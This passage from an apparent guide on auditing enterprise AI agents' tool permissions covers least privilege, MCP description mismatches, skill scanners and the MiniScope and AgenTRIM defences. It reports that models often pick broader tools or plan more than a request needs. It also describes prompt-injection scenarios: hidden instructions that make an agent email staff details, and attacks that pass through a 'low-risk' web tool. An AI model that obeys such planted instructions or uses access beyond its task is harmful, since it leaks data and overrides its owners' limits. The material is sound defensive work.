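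In one of its scenarios, which follows the path described above almost exactly, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The scenario is invented, but the agencies say organisations often grant broad permissions at the design stage. Their shorter examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

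Several of the recommendations address the gaps in a typical review:

- For a vague purpose, give the agent clear, constrained objectives and explicit rules about what it must not do.
- For missing ownership, state in policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.
- For approval given only once, check authorisation at every request, widen access in phases, and reduce it again after failures.
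- For forgotten agents, keep a registry of trusted agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and use credentials that expire when the job is complete.

The agencies also recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. This protects well against malicious tools but may do little about unneeded ones. A calendar editor from a reputable supplier would pass a security check even if a policy agent had no use for it. To catch this, a company would need a separate approved list for each agent, which the guidance doesn't specify. The guidance does advise limiting privileges to the minimum required for the task, but that helps only if the reviewer considers the agent's task rather than the tool's.

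OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* warns companies that a working connection to a system may give an agent access without authorising everything the agent might do there. A reviewer who approves "calendar" therefore still has to decide whether the agent may only read the calendar or also edit it.

*AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends combining automated analysis, which finds permissions an agent hasn't used, with periodic reviews by people. The reviewers supply context the software lacks, such as whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work and whether the agent's access still matches its role. AWS also recommends recording the findings and signing off each review. It warns against reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident, and against treating the findings as merely informational.

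It also warns against reviewing every agent equally often. Agents with broad permissions or tools that can change things need frequent reviews, while low-risk agents that only provide information need fewer. This could go wrong with the policy agent, which is described as only providing information but belongs in the frequently reviewed group because it can edit calendars. A company that sorts its agents by description will therefore review agents whose tools don't fit that description least often.

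Financial regulators seem to focus more on responsibility than on tools. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that Britain's senior managers regime and Australia's financial regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. This is a vendor's summary, not the text of any rule. Reviewers could at least ask the named person about the calendar editor, but accountability for outcomes doesn't oblige that person to examine the tool list before something goes wrong. The official investigation of the Otter.ai breach likewise attributed the breach to how people had handled the invitation, not to what the note-taker could do.

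### The case for broad grants

Reviewers may have good reason to approve a long tool list, because nobody knows before launch exactly what users will ask. The owner of the policy agent may expect questions about leave and find that half are about training days. If the agent can search only the handbook, it will fail on those questions, and staff may give up on it before the owner learns what they wanted. Nandakumara, whose company favours tight limits, concedes that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful.

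This argument is good for tools that read harmless information. It is weaker for tools that change things, because the owner can count the booking requests that the agent turned down to find out whether staff want that feature. The count will miss people who never thought to ask, but it doesn't put anyone's calendar at risk.

Reviews also take time. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) reports, from a vendor survey, that securing AI deployments makes them take longer. In a survey by Apono, another seller of access controls, 98% of security respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope, according to 24x7 Magazine's *Cybersecurity concerns slow AI agent adoption, report finds*. The question groups these outcomes together, although a delay is a drawback and a reduced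 scope may be what the review was meant to achieve.

Giving an agent narrow access can take substantial work. In Baron, 20% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining login arrangements for a typical agent takes four to ten days, and another 7% estimated more than ten. Baron suggests that this effort makes shared accounts and inherited permissions attractive shortcuts.

Slow reviews can reduce security. Help Net Security reports that 76% of employees in a Delinea survey said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. If a strict review takes two months, some teams will avoid it, and the company will end up with agents nobody has examined.

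The time argument applies mainly to excess permissions, however. Restricting a calendar tool to one calendar takes work, but leaving the tool out usually takes none and saves the work of connecting it. Refusing an unrelated tool is therefore usually the quickest option for a reviewer. The exception is a tool that comes in a bundle, because somebody has to switch it off.

General assistants have the strongest case for broad tool access. Someone who uses one assistant for email, travel and spreadsheets needs it to have tools for all of them, so a reviewer who insisted on a short list would prevent it from doing its job. For such an agent, it is more useful to review what it can reach during each request and which actions need confirmation. But an owner can easily call a narrower agent an assistant too. If nearly everyone who uses the staff agent asks about leave, its owner can't reasonably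 defend giving it a calendar editor by calling it general-purpose.

### What would make a broad grant temporary?

Most people who grant an agent broad access expect to reduce it once they understand the agent better. As Nandakumara told Help Net Security, "that day rarely comes". Keeping a tool takes no effort, but if software enforces an expiry date, the owner has to act to keep it.

For example, a company might give the policy agent an eight-week trial with four tools: the handbook search, a calendar reader, a calendar editor and a calculator. All four grants end on the last day. To renew a grant, the owner has to produce a real request from the trial that needed the tool and fell within the agent's written purpose. The search and the calendar reader would pass easily. The calculator might pass because of one question about part-year leave. The editor would pass only if staff had asked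 for bookings and the owner had decided that the agent should take them, which would mean changing its description.

Counting how often an agent used a tool would be a poor substitute for such a request. Staff may need a function only in December, when they ask about carrying over leave, and an agent may often call a tool it doesn't need.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise granting permissions only for as long as they are needed and setting an explicit expiry timer on any access that one agent passes to another. Many companies would first have to build the means to do this, since 42% of the leaders in Delinea's survey had no automatic way to remove an agent's access, even at the end of a session.

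Expiry dates can fail too. If a grant lapses without warning and the agent stops working, the team will learn to renew everything in advance as a formality. The agencies' preferred approach avoids this by starting with little access and adding more in phases. Nobody then has to take a tool away from a working agent, but the early version will turn down more requests. The Australian agency's later advice on using agents in cyber defence also has autonomy increasing only as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

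A company can combine the two by granting harmless read-only tools generously for the trial and holding back tools that can make changes until a request justifies them. Expiry dates are still worth setting on all of them, because they also remove an abandoned pilot's access if nobody renews it.

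## How can a reviewer find a mismatch?

A reviewer needs two lists to find a mismatch, one of the requests an agent should handle and one of the functions it can call. The work has four steps:

1. Write the agent's purpose as a list of requests.
2. List every function the agent can call, not just every connector.
3. Match each function to a request.
4. Check the results against the code and the logs.

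The requests come first so that the existing tools don't shape the purpose. Someone who knows the job, such as a member of the personnel department, should write them in words an employee might type. Twenty or thirty requests is a reasonable start for an agent with a narrow job. The list should include rare requests, such as "Can I carry five days over into January?", and a few that the agent should turn down, such as "Book Friday off for me". A function that helps only with requests the agent should turn down is an excess capability. If the agent is already running, its past conversations are a good source of wording, but the owner has to decide which of those requests belong to its job.

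A reviewer should get the list of functions from the agent's program, since an approval form may name only a connector, such as "Calendar". A developer can record a message the program sends to the model and copy the tool list from it. One message is enough for a first-generation agent. The recording will include functions that came in a bundle or that an MCP server added after the approval. Each sub-agent needs its own list, and so do the scripts inside any skills the agent loads.

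For a general-purpose tool such as a shell or code interpreter, the reviewer should also note which files, accounts and network addresses the tool can reach.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent has 12 functions, and its purpose is to answer questions from a company's leave policy. The reviewer applies the plausible-link test to each function and writes down the best request anyone can name for it.

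| Functions | Number | Best request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search policies; read a policy | 2 | "How much parental leave can I take?" | Needed |
| Open a support ticket | 1 | "My leave balance looks wrong. Can someone check it?" | Owner must justify |
| Look up a member of staff | 1 | "Who approves my leave?" | Owner must justify |
| Fetch a web page | 1 | "What does the government page linked in the policy say?" | Owner must justify |
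| List, create, edit and delete calendar events | 4 | None within the purpose | Excess |
| Search email; send email | 2 | None within the purpose | Excess |
| Run code | 1 | "I joined in March. How many days do I get?" | Excess, because a calculator is enough |

An employee could reasonably ask who approves her leave, but it isn't clear that an agent working from the policy should answer. The reviewer can't settle this alone, so the owner should either add the request to the written purpose or remove the function. The same applies to the ticket and the web page.

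The excess share puts a number on the result. Let *G* be the set of functions the agent has and *N* the set its purpose needs. Then *G* \ *N* is the set of functions that are in *G* but not in *N*, and the vertical bars below mean "the number of functions in":

excess share = |*G* \ *N*| / |*G*|

The excess share is 7/12 (58%) if the owner justifies all three doubtful functions and 10/12 (83%) if the owner justifies none. The reviewer should report both figures until the owner decides.

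*N* can include functions that the agent doesn't have, such as the calculator. These don't affect the excess share, which measures only surplus functions, so an agent can have an excess share of zero and still be unable to do its job.

The share also depends on how a developer has divided up the tools. If a single function handled all four calendar actions, the agent would have nine functions, four of them excess, and its share would fall to 44% even though it could do the same things. Adding five functions for searching policies would lower the original 58% to 41% without removing any excess functions. The share is useful for comparing one agent before and after a clean-up, but it is a poor way to rank agents from different developers. It also gives listing events the same weight as sending email, so the reviewer should always report the list of functions along with the number.

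The owner should consider the doubtful functions together as well as separately. The staff lookup and the web function each meet a reasonable request, but together they could leak personal details. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation to skill marketplaces. They found evidence of both credential access and a network connection in 397 of 6,309 skills, few enough for people to read.

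### Checking the code behind a description

A reviewer who matches functions to requests relies on the functions' descriptions, which can be wrong. MCP has no built-in way to check a description against the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They found that 1,907 tools (9.93%) had descriptions that didn't match their code, and that 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

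The mismatches that matter here are tools that do more than their descriptions state. About a quarter of all the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools, mainly involved undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the city the user asked about and reports it to an analytics service. Many other mismatches don't give an agent any extra power. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a tool whose code could not do everything in its description.

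The program DCIChecker collects the code that runs when an agent calls a tool, including helper functions up to three calls away, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model to judge whether the tool's description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker prompts the model to compare the two arguments and give a final answer.

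The researchers tested this on 400 tools that they had also checked by hand. When they asked only whether the description and code were consistent, they found 47% of the real mismatches. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, they found all of them, but about a fifth of the warnings were false. The full method found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 4% of its warnings were false.

The 97.5% is probably too high for everyday use. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the test, but it flagged only about 11% of the tools with usable descriptions in the full collection. Of the 200 test tools it had passed, five (2.5%) had mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full collection, and caught about 83% of all mismatches. An estimate based on five misses is uncertain, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that a tool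 has no mismatch just because DCIChecker passed it.

Descriptions of a tool's inputs can be wrong too. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, reports 3,449 cases in which the stated meaning of an input didn't match the schema or the code.

Reviewers with little time can start with servers that have already shown a problem, because mismatches cluster. Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the mismatches. One misleading description is therefore a good reason to read the rest of that server's code. A reviewer who can't read code can ask the developer which systems each function changes and which outside addresses it contacts.

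### What can logs prove?

Logs show which functions an agent has called. They are a good way to discover requests that nobody anticipated, but a lack of calls to a function is weak evidence that the agent does not need it.

Suppose an agent calls a certain function in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no calls in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate still compatible with a silent log is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

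(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the leave agent has handled 600 questions without sending an email, it could still be sending emails in up to 1 in 200 runs (3/600). At 40 questions a day, that would be one email per working week. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without an email.

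Pandey and colleagues reason the same way about the scanner they used to look for malicious skills. They read 140 of the skills it had cleared and found no missed threats. They therefore estimate that at most about 2.1% (3/140) of the cleared skills are threats, rather than claiming that none are.

Real runs are rarely independent, so the true limit is usually looser than the one the formula gives. Six hundred questions from three weeks in May are weak evidence of how employees will use the agent in December, and a few keen employees may have asked most of them. A reviewer also can't learn from logs of ordinary work how the agent will respond to attacks. An agent that has never sent an email for an employee may still send one the first time it reads a document with hidden instructions.

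A single trial run is even weaker evidence. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could record what happened. Half of the skills contained evidence that they could use a shell, but only about one in twelve runs recorded a shell command. A single run uses only a small part of what a skill can do. Even the recorded commands may have had nothing to do with the skills. In a smaller group of skills that also had a control run, the test agent used a shell in every control run.

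A logged call doesn't prove that the agent needed the function. In ToolPrivBench and FORTIS, models often chose broader tools than the request required. For each logged call, the reviewer should find the request that prompted it, check that the request is on the list, and ask whether a narrower function would have been enough.

### From phone apps to agent skills

Researchers began automating this kind of comparison on phone apps. In 2011, an Android app had to declare its permissions, such as use of the camera, before the user installed it. Felt, Chin and colleagues built a program called Stowaway, described in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), to find permissions that an app requested but didn't use.

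Stowaway's developers first had to work out which permission was required for each method, an operation that an app can ask the phone to perform. Android's documentation gave this information for only 78 methods. The developers ran automated tests on a modified version of Android that recorded every permission check, and found 1,259 methods that required a permission. Stowaway then searched an app's code for these methods, worked out the largest set of permissions the app could need, and compared it with the set the app had requested.

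About a third of the 940 apps requested permissions they didn't need. Among the overprivileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had just one extra permission and 94% had no more than four. Felt and colleagues checked 42 warnings by hand and found three (7%) were false. Two came from apps that ran shell commands, whose permissions Stowaway's map didn't cover. The researchers didn't measure how many unneeded permissions Stowaway missed.

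Many of the extra permissions were mistakes. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. Other developers had followed bad advice on message boards or forgotten to remove a permission they had used for testing. Some agents have surplus tools for similarly ordinary reasons.

Stowaway compares an app's permissions with its code, not with its purpose. A torch app that read the user's contacts would pass, because its code would use the permission. Later Android tools addressed this by analysing the app's store description. Some searched it for a sentence that explained why the app needed, for example, the address book. CHABADA, which Gorla and colleagues published in 2014, compared an app's behaviour with its advertised functions. These tools come closer to the plausible-link test, because a store description is a kind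 of declared purpose.

### Skills that can do more than they declare

A skill's author can list its tools in the header of its instruction file, much as an Android app lists its permissions. Skills tend to access more than the header lists, whereas phone apps tended to request permissions they didn't use.

Pandey and colleagues had a language model read every file in each skill and record what the skill could do. They found evidence that half of the skills could use a shell, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could contact outside servers, and 13% could access credentials. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't appear to use, and 22% matched. The first two groups both include the 157 skills with both kinds of error.

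The difference between apps and skills comes from enforcement. Android blocked any protected operation that an app had no permission for, so a developer who requested too few permissions had an app that didn't work, while one who requested too many might never notice. A skill's list names the tools that its author wants to approve in advance, which in at least one major agent lets the agent use them without asking the user. The skill can still use unlisted tools, so an author who forgets to list the shell loses very little.

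Omitting a tool from a skill's header misleads the reviewer but leaves the agent's confirmation prompts in place. Listing a tool the skill doesn't need is worse in one respect, because it can remove the prompt for that tool. A reviewer should therefore treat unneeded tools in the header as findings, but never rely on the header as the list of what a skill can do.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, contrast skills with ChatGPT's early plugins, which could perform only the operations declared in their published manifest. They point out that a skill does not have to state what it needs, so a company that runs one in a sandbox cannot tell whether the sandbox is restrictive enough.

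The contrast with phone apps makes sense, but the exact percentages are uncertain. If the scanner lists a capability that a skill doesn't have, the skill's header will seem to understate what the skill can do. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict on malicious intent, but they had no independent data for checking the scanner's list of capabilities. The results also varied by marketplace. Among skills that listed any tools, 88% of those on ClawHub left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp, so the overall 59% is a poor guide to any other collection.

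These figures compare what a skill declares with what it can do, but they don't measure what it needs. A skill that converts video files may need a shell even if its header doesn't list one, and an accurate header can list tools that the skill's purpose doesn't justify.

### Scanners that look for risky or unexpected behaviour

Some scanners only list what a server can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents one such scanner, mcp-sec-audit. It searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and commands that suggest risky operations, such as starting another program. It can also run a server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record how the server uses files, the network and other programs.

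The program flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) in a benchmark of tools with malicious descriptions. In a second test, on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the keyword search flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. The sandbox run flagged all nine.

The nine-out-of-nine result is less impressive than it sounds because Huang and colleagues report no test on harmless servers, so we can't tell how often the program raises false alarms. Five of the seven JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The score may mostly reflect something these servers have in common, such as how they start up. A reviewer can use mcp-sec-audit to look for functions missing from the list, but still has to decide which ones the agent needs.

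*SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) compares a skill's behaviour with its purpose, though only for personal data. The paper's program finds each point where a skill reads, infers, saves, sends or deletes such data, and a language model judges whether the skill's stated purpose and the usual expectations for that kind of data support that action. The program flagged 307 of the 563 skills that handled personal data (54.5%). One skill offered to let users talk to their Apple Health data, but its instructions were to send health questions to an outside service that its description didn't mention.

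Human annotators agreed with 83.2% of the program's judgements that they could resolve, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa, a measure that corrects for this, was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is low for a program that gives verdicts, so a flag is a reason for a reviewer to look more closely, and the 54.5% is a rough figure.

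Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues also faced overly broad purposes, so they added a fixed rule that credentials, health data and other people's confidences must stay on the user's machine unless the skill requires the user's consent to share them. Reviewers of company agents could adopt a similar rule, for example by requiring a specific request to justify any function that can send data outside the company, even if the agent's purpose is as broad as "help staff".

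### Removing a function and trying again

The most direct way to test whether an agent needs a function is to remove it and repeat the request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this test for skills. The program maps a skill's instructions and code as a network of actions, such as reading a file or sending a report, and marks those that may not fit the skill's description. It then writes user requests that should lead to each marked action.

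SkillScope runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the original skill and once with the marked action removed or disabled. A language model judges whether the second run still did what the user asked and, separately, whether the request authorised the action. The action counts as over-privileged if the task succeeded without it or if the request didn't authorise it.

One skill in the study, "deep-work", records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for the last seven days, the skill only needs to read its records and draw the chart. Its instructions also include two steps that the chart doesn't require: sending the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and collecting details of the user's computer and command history.

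In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others. When Wu and colleagues replaced the two runs of the skill with a model's opinion of whether the action was necessary, SkillScope caught 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

SkillScope then checked 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It flagged possible problems in 8,328 and confirmed them in 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills checked. SkillScope is stricter than the plausible-link test because it judges an action against one request at a time, so some of the 6,590 skills may contain only what their overall purpose needs.

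The number of false alarms is also hard to estimate. At the test's rate of 6 in 100, the roughly 62,000 remaining skills would produce about 3,700 false alarms, more than half the number of confirmed skills. But when the researchers checked 300 of the confirmed skills by hand, they judged about 94% to be valid. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually difficult, since the team chose the sample to cover many kinds of operation. If not, the people who did the later check may have accepted the program's findings too readily, in which case 9.6% is too high.

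A reviewer can do a small version of this test without special software. For the leave agent, the developer makes a copy without the seven excess functions and runs both versions on the written list of requests, using test accounts so no real email goes out. If the copy's answers are just as good, the agent didn't need those functions for those requests. If the copy gets part-year leave wrong, that is a reason to add a calculator.

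The developer should repeat each request, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Running 30 requests three times each gives 90 runs. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate could still be 1 in 30 by the same 3/*n* rule, and repeated requests are less informative than 90 different ones.

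## What is gained and lost by taking tools away?

Suppose a review of the leave agent finds a function that sends email. The owner can delete it, replace it with a narrower function, have a person approve each use, or make it available only for requests that need it. To compare these remedies, imagine that a policy document contains hidden instructions to look up an employee and email her details to an outsider.

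### Four remedies for the same function

To delete the email function, the developer removes it from the list of tools the program sends to the model, disconnects the mail account behind it and reruns the test requests. The model then has no email function to call, even if it follows the hidden instructions. Disconnecting the account is easy to forget, but it matters because stored credentials can work without the tool, as they did in the Drift thefts.

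To replace the function, the developer first lists the requests that justify sending a message. If the only one is "Tell personnel my leave balance looks wrong", a function that sends messages only to the personnel department is enough. The hidden instructions can still trigger a message, but only personnel will receive it. However, someone has to write and maintain the new function.

With approval, when the model calls the function, the program pauses and shows the employee the recipient and the text. It sends the email only if she agrees, so the defence depends on her noticing the strange address. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how often products ask. Claude asked before every call to a tool from a custom MCP server, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only before high-risk actions, such as using the network. ChatGPT asked once, when the user connected an account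 such as Gmail. Asking every time lets users catch mistakes but tires them, while asking once gives them no chance to catch later mistakes.

With a per-task grant, software decides which tools the agent gets for each request, or even for each step. The agent has no email function while it answers a question about parental leave, so the hidden instructions fail. But it does have the function when an employee asks it to send personnel a form, and an attack that arrives during that request can use it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* builds this idea into its definition of an agent as a single run on a single task. The same program working on tomorrow's schedule counts as a new run.

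| Remedy | What hidden instructions can still do | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the function | Nothing with this function | Any request that needed it fails | A tool with no link to the purpose |
| Replace it with a narrower one | Misuse the narrow function | Writing and maintaining the replacement | A useful tool that can do too much |
| Ask a person before each use | Anything the person approves by mistake | The person's time and attention | A rare action that is hard to undo |
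| Grant it per task | Use it during tasks that include it | Software that must choose correctly | A tool that only some requests need |

Deletion is the right remedy for a tool with no link to the agent's purpose, because the other three remedies take work to preserve a function that no request needs. If a tool is needed only rarely, it is better to grant it just for the tasks that need it. For example, if employees can ask the agent to carry over leave only in December, the function that files those requests can stay off for every other question. When a mistake would be hard to reverse, the owner can also require approval for each use. Someone who sees one approval request a month will probably read it more carefully than someone who sees thirty a day.

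### How MiniScope calculates permissions

Granting access task by task requires a way to decide what each task needs. MiniScope, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM, calculates this for agents that work in a user's own accounts. It relies on OAuth scopes, the units of permission that services such as Gmail already offer. Each scope allows a set of individual operations, such as reading or deleting a calendar event.

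1. MiniScope takes from each service's public documentation the methods that each scope allows. It ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does and more.
2. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. A scope's cost is the number of methods it allows.
4. If the user hasn't granted those scopes yet, MiniScope asks her. She can refuse, or allow them once, for the session or always.
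5. MiniScope checks each call against her grants and only then adds her real credentials, which the agent never holds.

The third step is an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with whole-number choices. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ᵥ be the scope's cost. MiniScope minimises

Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one selected scope allows it.

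Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can allow more methods in total than choosing one broader scope. In an invented example, an agent plans two calls. Scope A allows three methods, including the first call, and scope B allows three others, including the second. Scope C allows four methods, including both calls. The narrowest scope for each call is A for the first and B for the second, which together allow six methods, while C alone covers the plan with four. Such choices are common in practice. In Google Calendar, the agent could get permission for 24 of the 37 methods in more than one way.

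The number of methods is a crude measure of risk, because a method that lists calendars counts as much as one that deletes them. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure.

The MiniScope paper tests its system on ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, that offer between 32 and 247 methods each. A language model wrote the test requests because real ones are private. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time (the paper's introduction says 1–7%), not counting the time a user takes to answer. Requests that involved several applications took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 4.91 without it. They took 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions instead. Commercial models found the smallest set of permissions only 70–83% of the time.

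Zhu and colleagues also compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connectors with those the connectors' tools needed. Six connectors requested access to between 1.1 and 2.5 times as many methods as necessary. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector, for example, requested access to 12 methods when its tools needed 5. It could therefore have changed or deleted events, although ChatGPT presented it as read-only. These ratios measure excess permissions, not unused tools.

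MiniScope's main limitation is that it finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, and models often plan more than the user's request needs. If an agent plans to search a user's email to answer a question about her calendar, MiniScope works out the narrowest scope for searching email and asks her to grant it. She then has to notice that the search is unnecessary.

Permissions can also build up. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, a user who chose "Always allow" every time had to answer permission prompts only for the first few requests. After that, the agent had standing access again.

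### How AgenTRIM grants tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) decides which tools the agent may use at every step instead of once per plan. Before launch, it reads the agent's code to list its tools, then triggers each one in a trial run to confirm what it does. By default, it labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk.

While the agent works, AgenTRIM looks at the calls it proposes at each step:

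- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available.
- If all are high-risk, only the proposed tools are available.
- If the agent proposes a mixture, only low-risk tools are available, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A language model then checks each high-risk call against a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, which hidden instructions may have influenced. If a banking agent reads a file with instructions to send money to a stranger, the model can reject the payment because it is unrelated to the task.

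The team tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 629 versions of those tasks that contain an attack. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents, including results for two of the benchmark's own defences.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
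| Tool filter, which hides tools the task seems not to need | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| Repeating the user's request to the model | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

The increase in completed tasks is more likely due to AgenTRIM's progress summaries than to the removal of tools. The agent completed significantly fewer tasks when the researchers turned the summaries off, and repeating the user's request, which removed no tools, helped slightly more than AgenTRIM did. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AgenTRIM slightly reduced the share of completed tasks, from 67.4% to 66.0%.

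AgenTRIM is much slower than MiniScope. It took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and cost about twice as much. Some attacks also get through because they use tools labelled "low-risk". One attack only asked the agent to visit a website, which counts as reading, and it succeeded about half the time. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were of this kind. A company can relabel the web tool as high-risk, but agents completed far fewer tasks when every tool was labelled that way.

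AgenTRIM also does not check tools against the agent's purpose. If an agent that handles leave requests can search email, that function stays available at every low-risk step, so the owner still has to delete it.

### A ceiling, a classifier and banned combinations

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which Noyan presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the agent's role and combines three controls on permissions. A ceiling sets the most permissions an agent in a given role can ever have. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, reads each task and narrows the permissions to those the task needs. A list of banned combinations then blocks dangerous pairs of permissions, even if each is acceptable alone.

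Suppose an agent that handles employee leave can be given at most three tools: policy search, staff lookup and web access. When an employee asks who approves her leave, a classifier keeps only staff lookup. If hidden instructions cause the classifier to add web access, a rule against having both tools at once still prevents the agent from sending staff details to a website.

The design uses three layers because each has a weakness. The ceiling is the same for every task, injected text can manipulate the classifier, and the bans are predictable but coarse. A tool with no link to the role should be above the ceiling, which has the same effect as deleting it.

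Noyan's evidence is preliminary and consists of 600 invented workplace tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. At first, a task needed a permission above the role's ceiling in 46 cases. Revising the tasks and the company policy together reduced this to 3. Noyan says this doesn't prove the design performs well.

A follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), tested the full design. A classifier with 355 million parameters, small enough to run on a company's own machine, sorted tasks as well as a leading large model. When an attacker bypassed the classifier, the bans reduced the attack surface by 11.5–13.6%. Most of the attack surface remained, so a company that relies on this design should set the ceiling carefully.

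### What a long tool list costs

Owners may want to shorten a tool list for performance as well as safety. Each tool description that accompanies a message to the model uses tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. If an agent has *u* unneeded functions, each description takes *d* tokens and a request takes *m* messages to the model, the waste is

*u* × *d* × *m* tokens.

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 descriptions of methods and permissions that took about 50,000 tokens for each of two sets of applications. The sets had 171 and 465 methods, which suggests that *d* is roughly 100 to 300 tokens. At 150 tokens each, the leave agent's seven excess functions would waste 4,200 tokens on a request that takes four messages. The added cost is smaller than this suggests, because providers usually charge less for text they have stored from an earlier message.

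*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on accuracy. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of workplace tasks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, for which they built 60 specific tools. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with 20 specific tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved completely.

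| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tools only | 24.1% | 25.3% | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Specific tools and a shell | 50.0% | 47.7% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| Shell only | 50.6% | 47.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Programs that can use only the specific tools | 29.9% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 20.6% |

In tests by Mak and colleagues, agents that had a shell did about equally well with and without the specific tools, and used 26–54% fewer tokens in total without them. Shorter tool lists explain only part of that reduction, because the agents also worked differently. The specific tools mostly duplicated what a shell can do, so these results apply to removing redundant tools. Mak and colleagues didn't test unrelated tools, such as a calendar editor in an agent that never books anything.

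### Why counting tools misleads

Removing a single tool, the shell, had a much larger effect. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 solved 50.0% of tasks with 61 tools and 24.1% with the 60 that remained. On APEX-Agents, it solved more tasks with only a shell than with 20 specific tools and no shell. A company that limited each agent to five tools would therefore reject the agent with 20 tools and approve the shell-only agent, even though the shell-only agent is more capable.

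The number of tools is also a poor measure of potential harm, since one shell with open access is more dangerous than 20 functions that only search policies. A reviewer should therefore compare what agents can read, change and send before and after a clean-up, because agents with fewer tools may still be able to do more.

The gap between the shell and the specific tools may be partly due to the tools the researchers built, and better ones might narrow it. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell alone where a company can isolate the code it runs. Where security rules require a fixed list of tools, they recommend letting the model write small programs that can use only those tools. These programs used 15–57% fewer tokens than separate tool calls, with broadly similar success.

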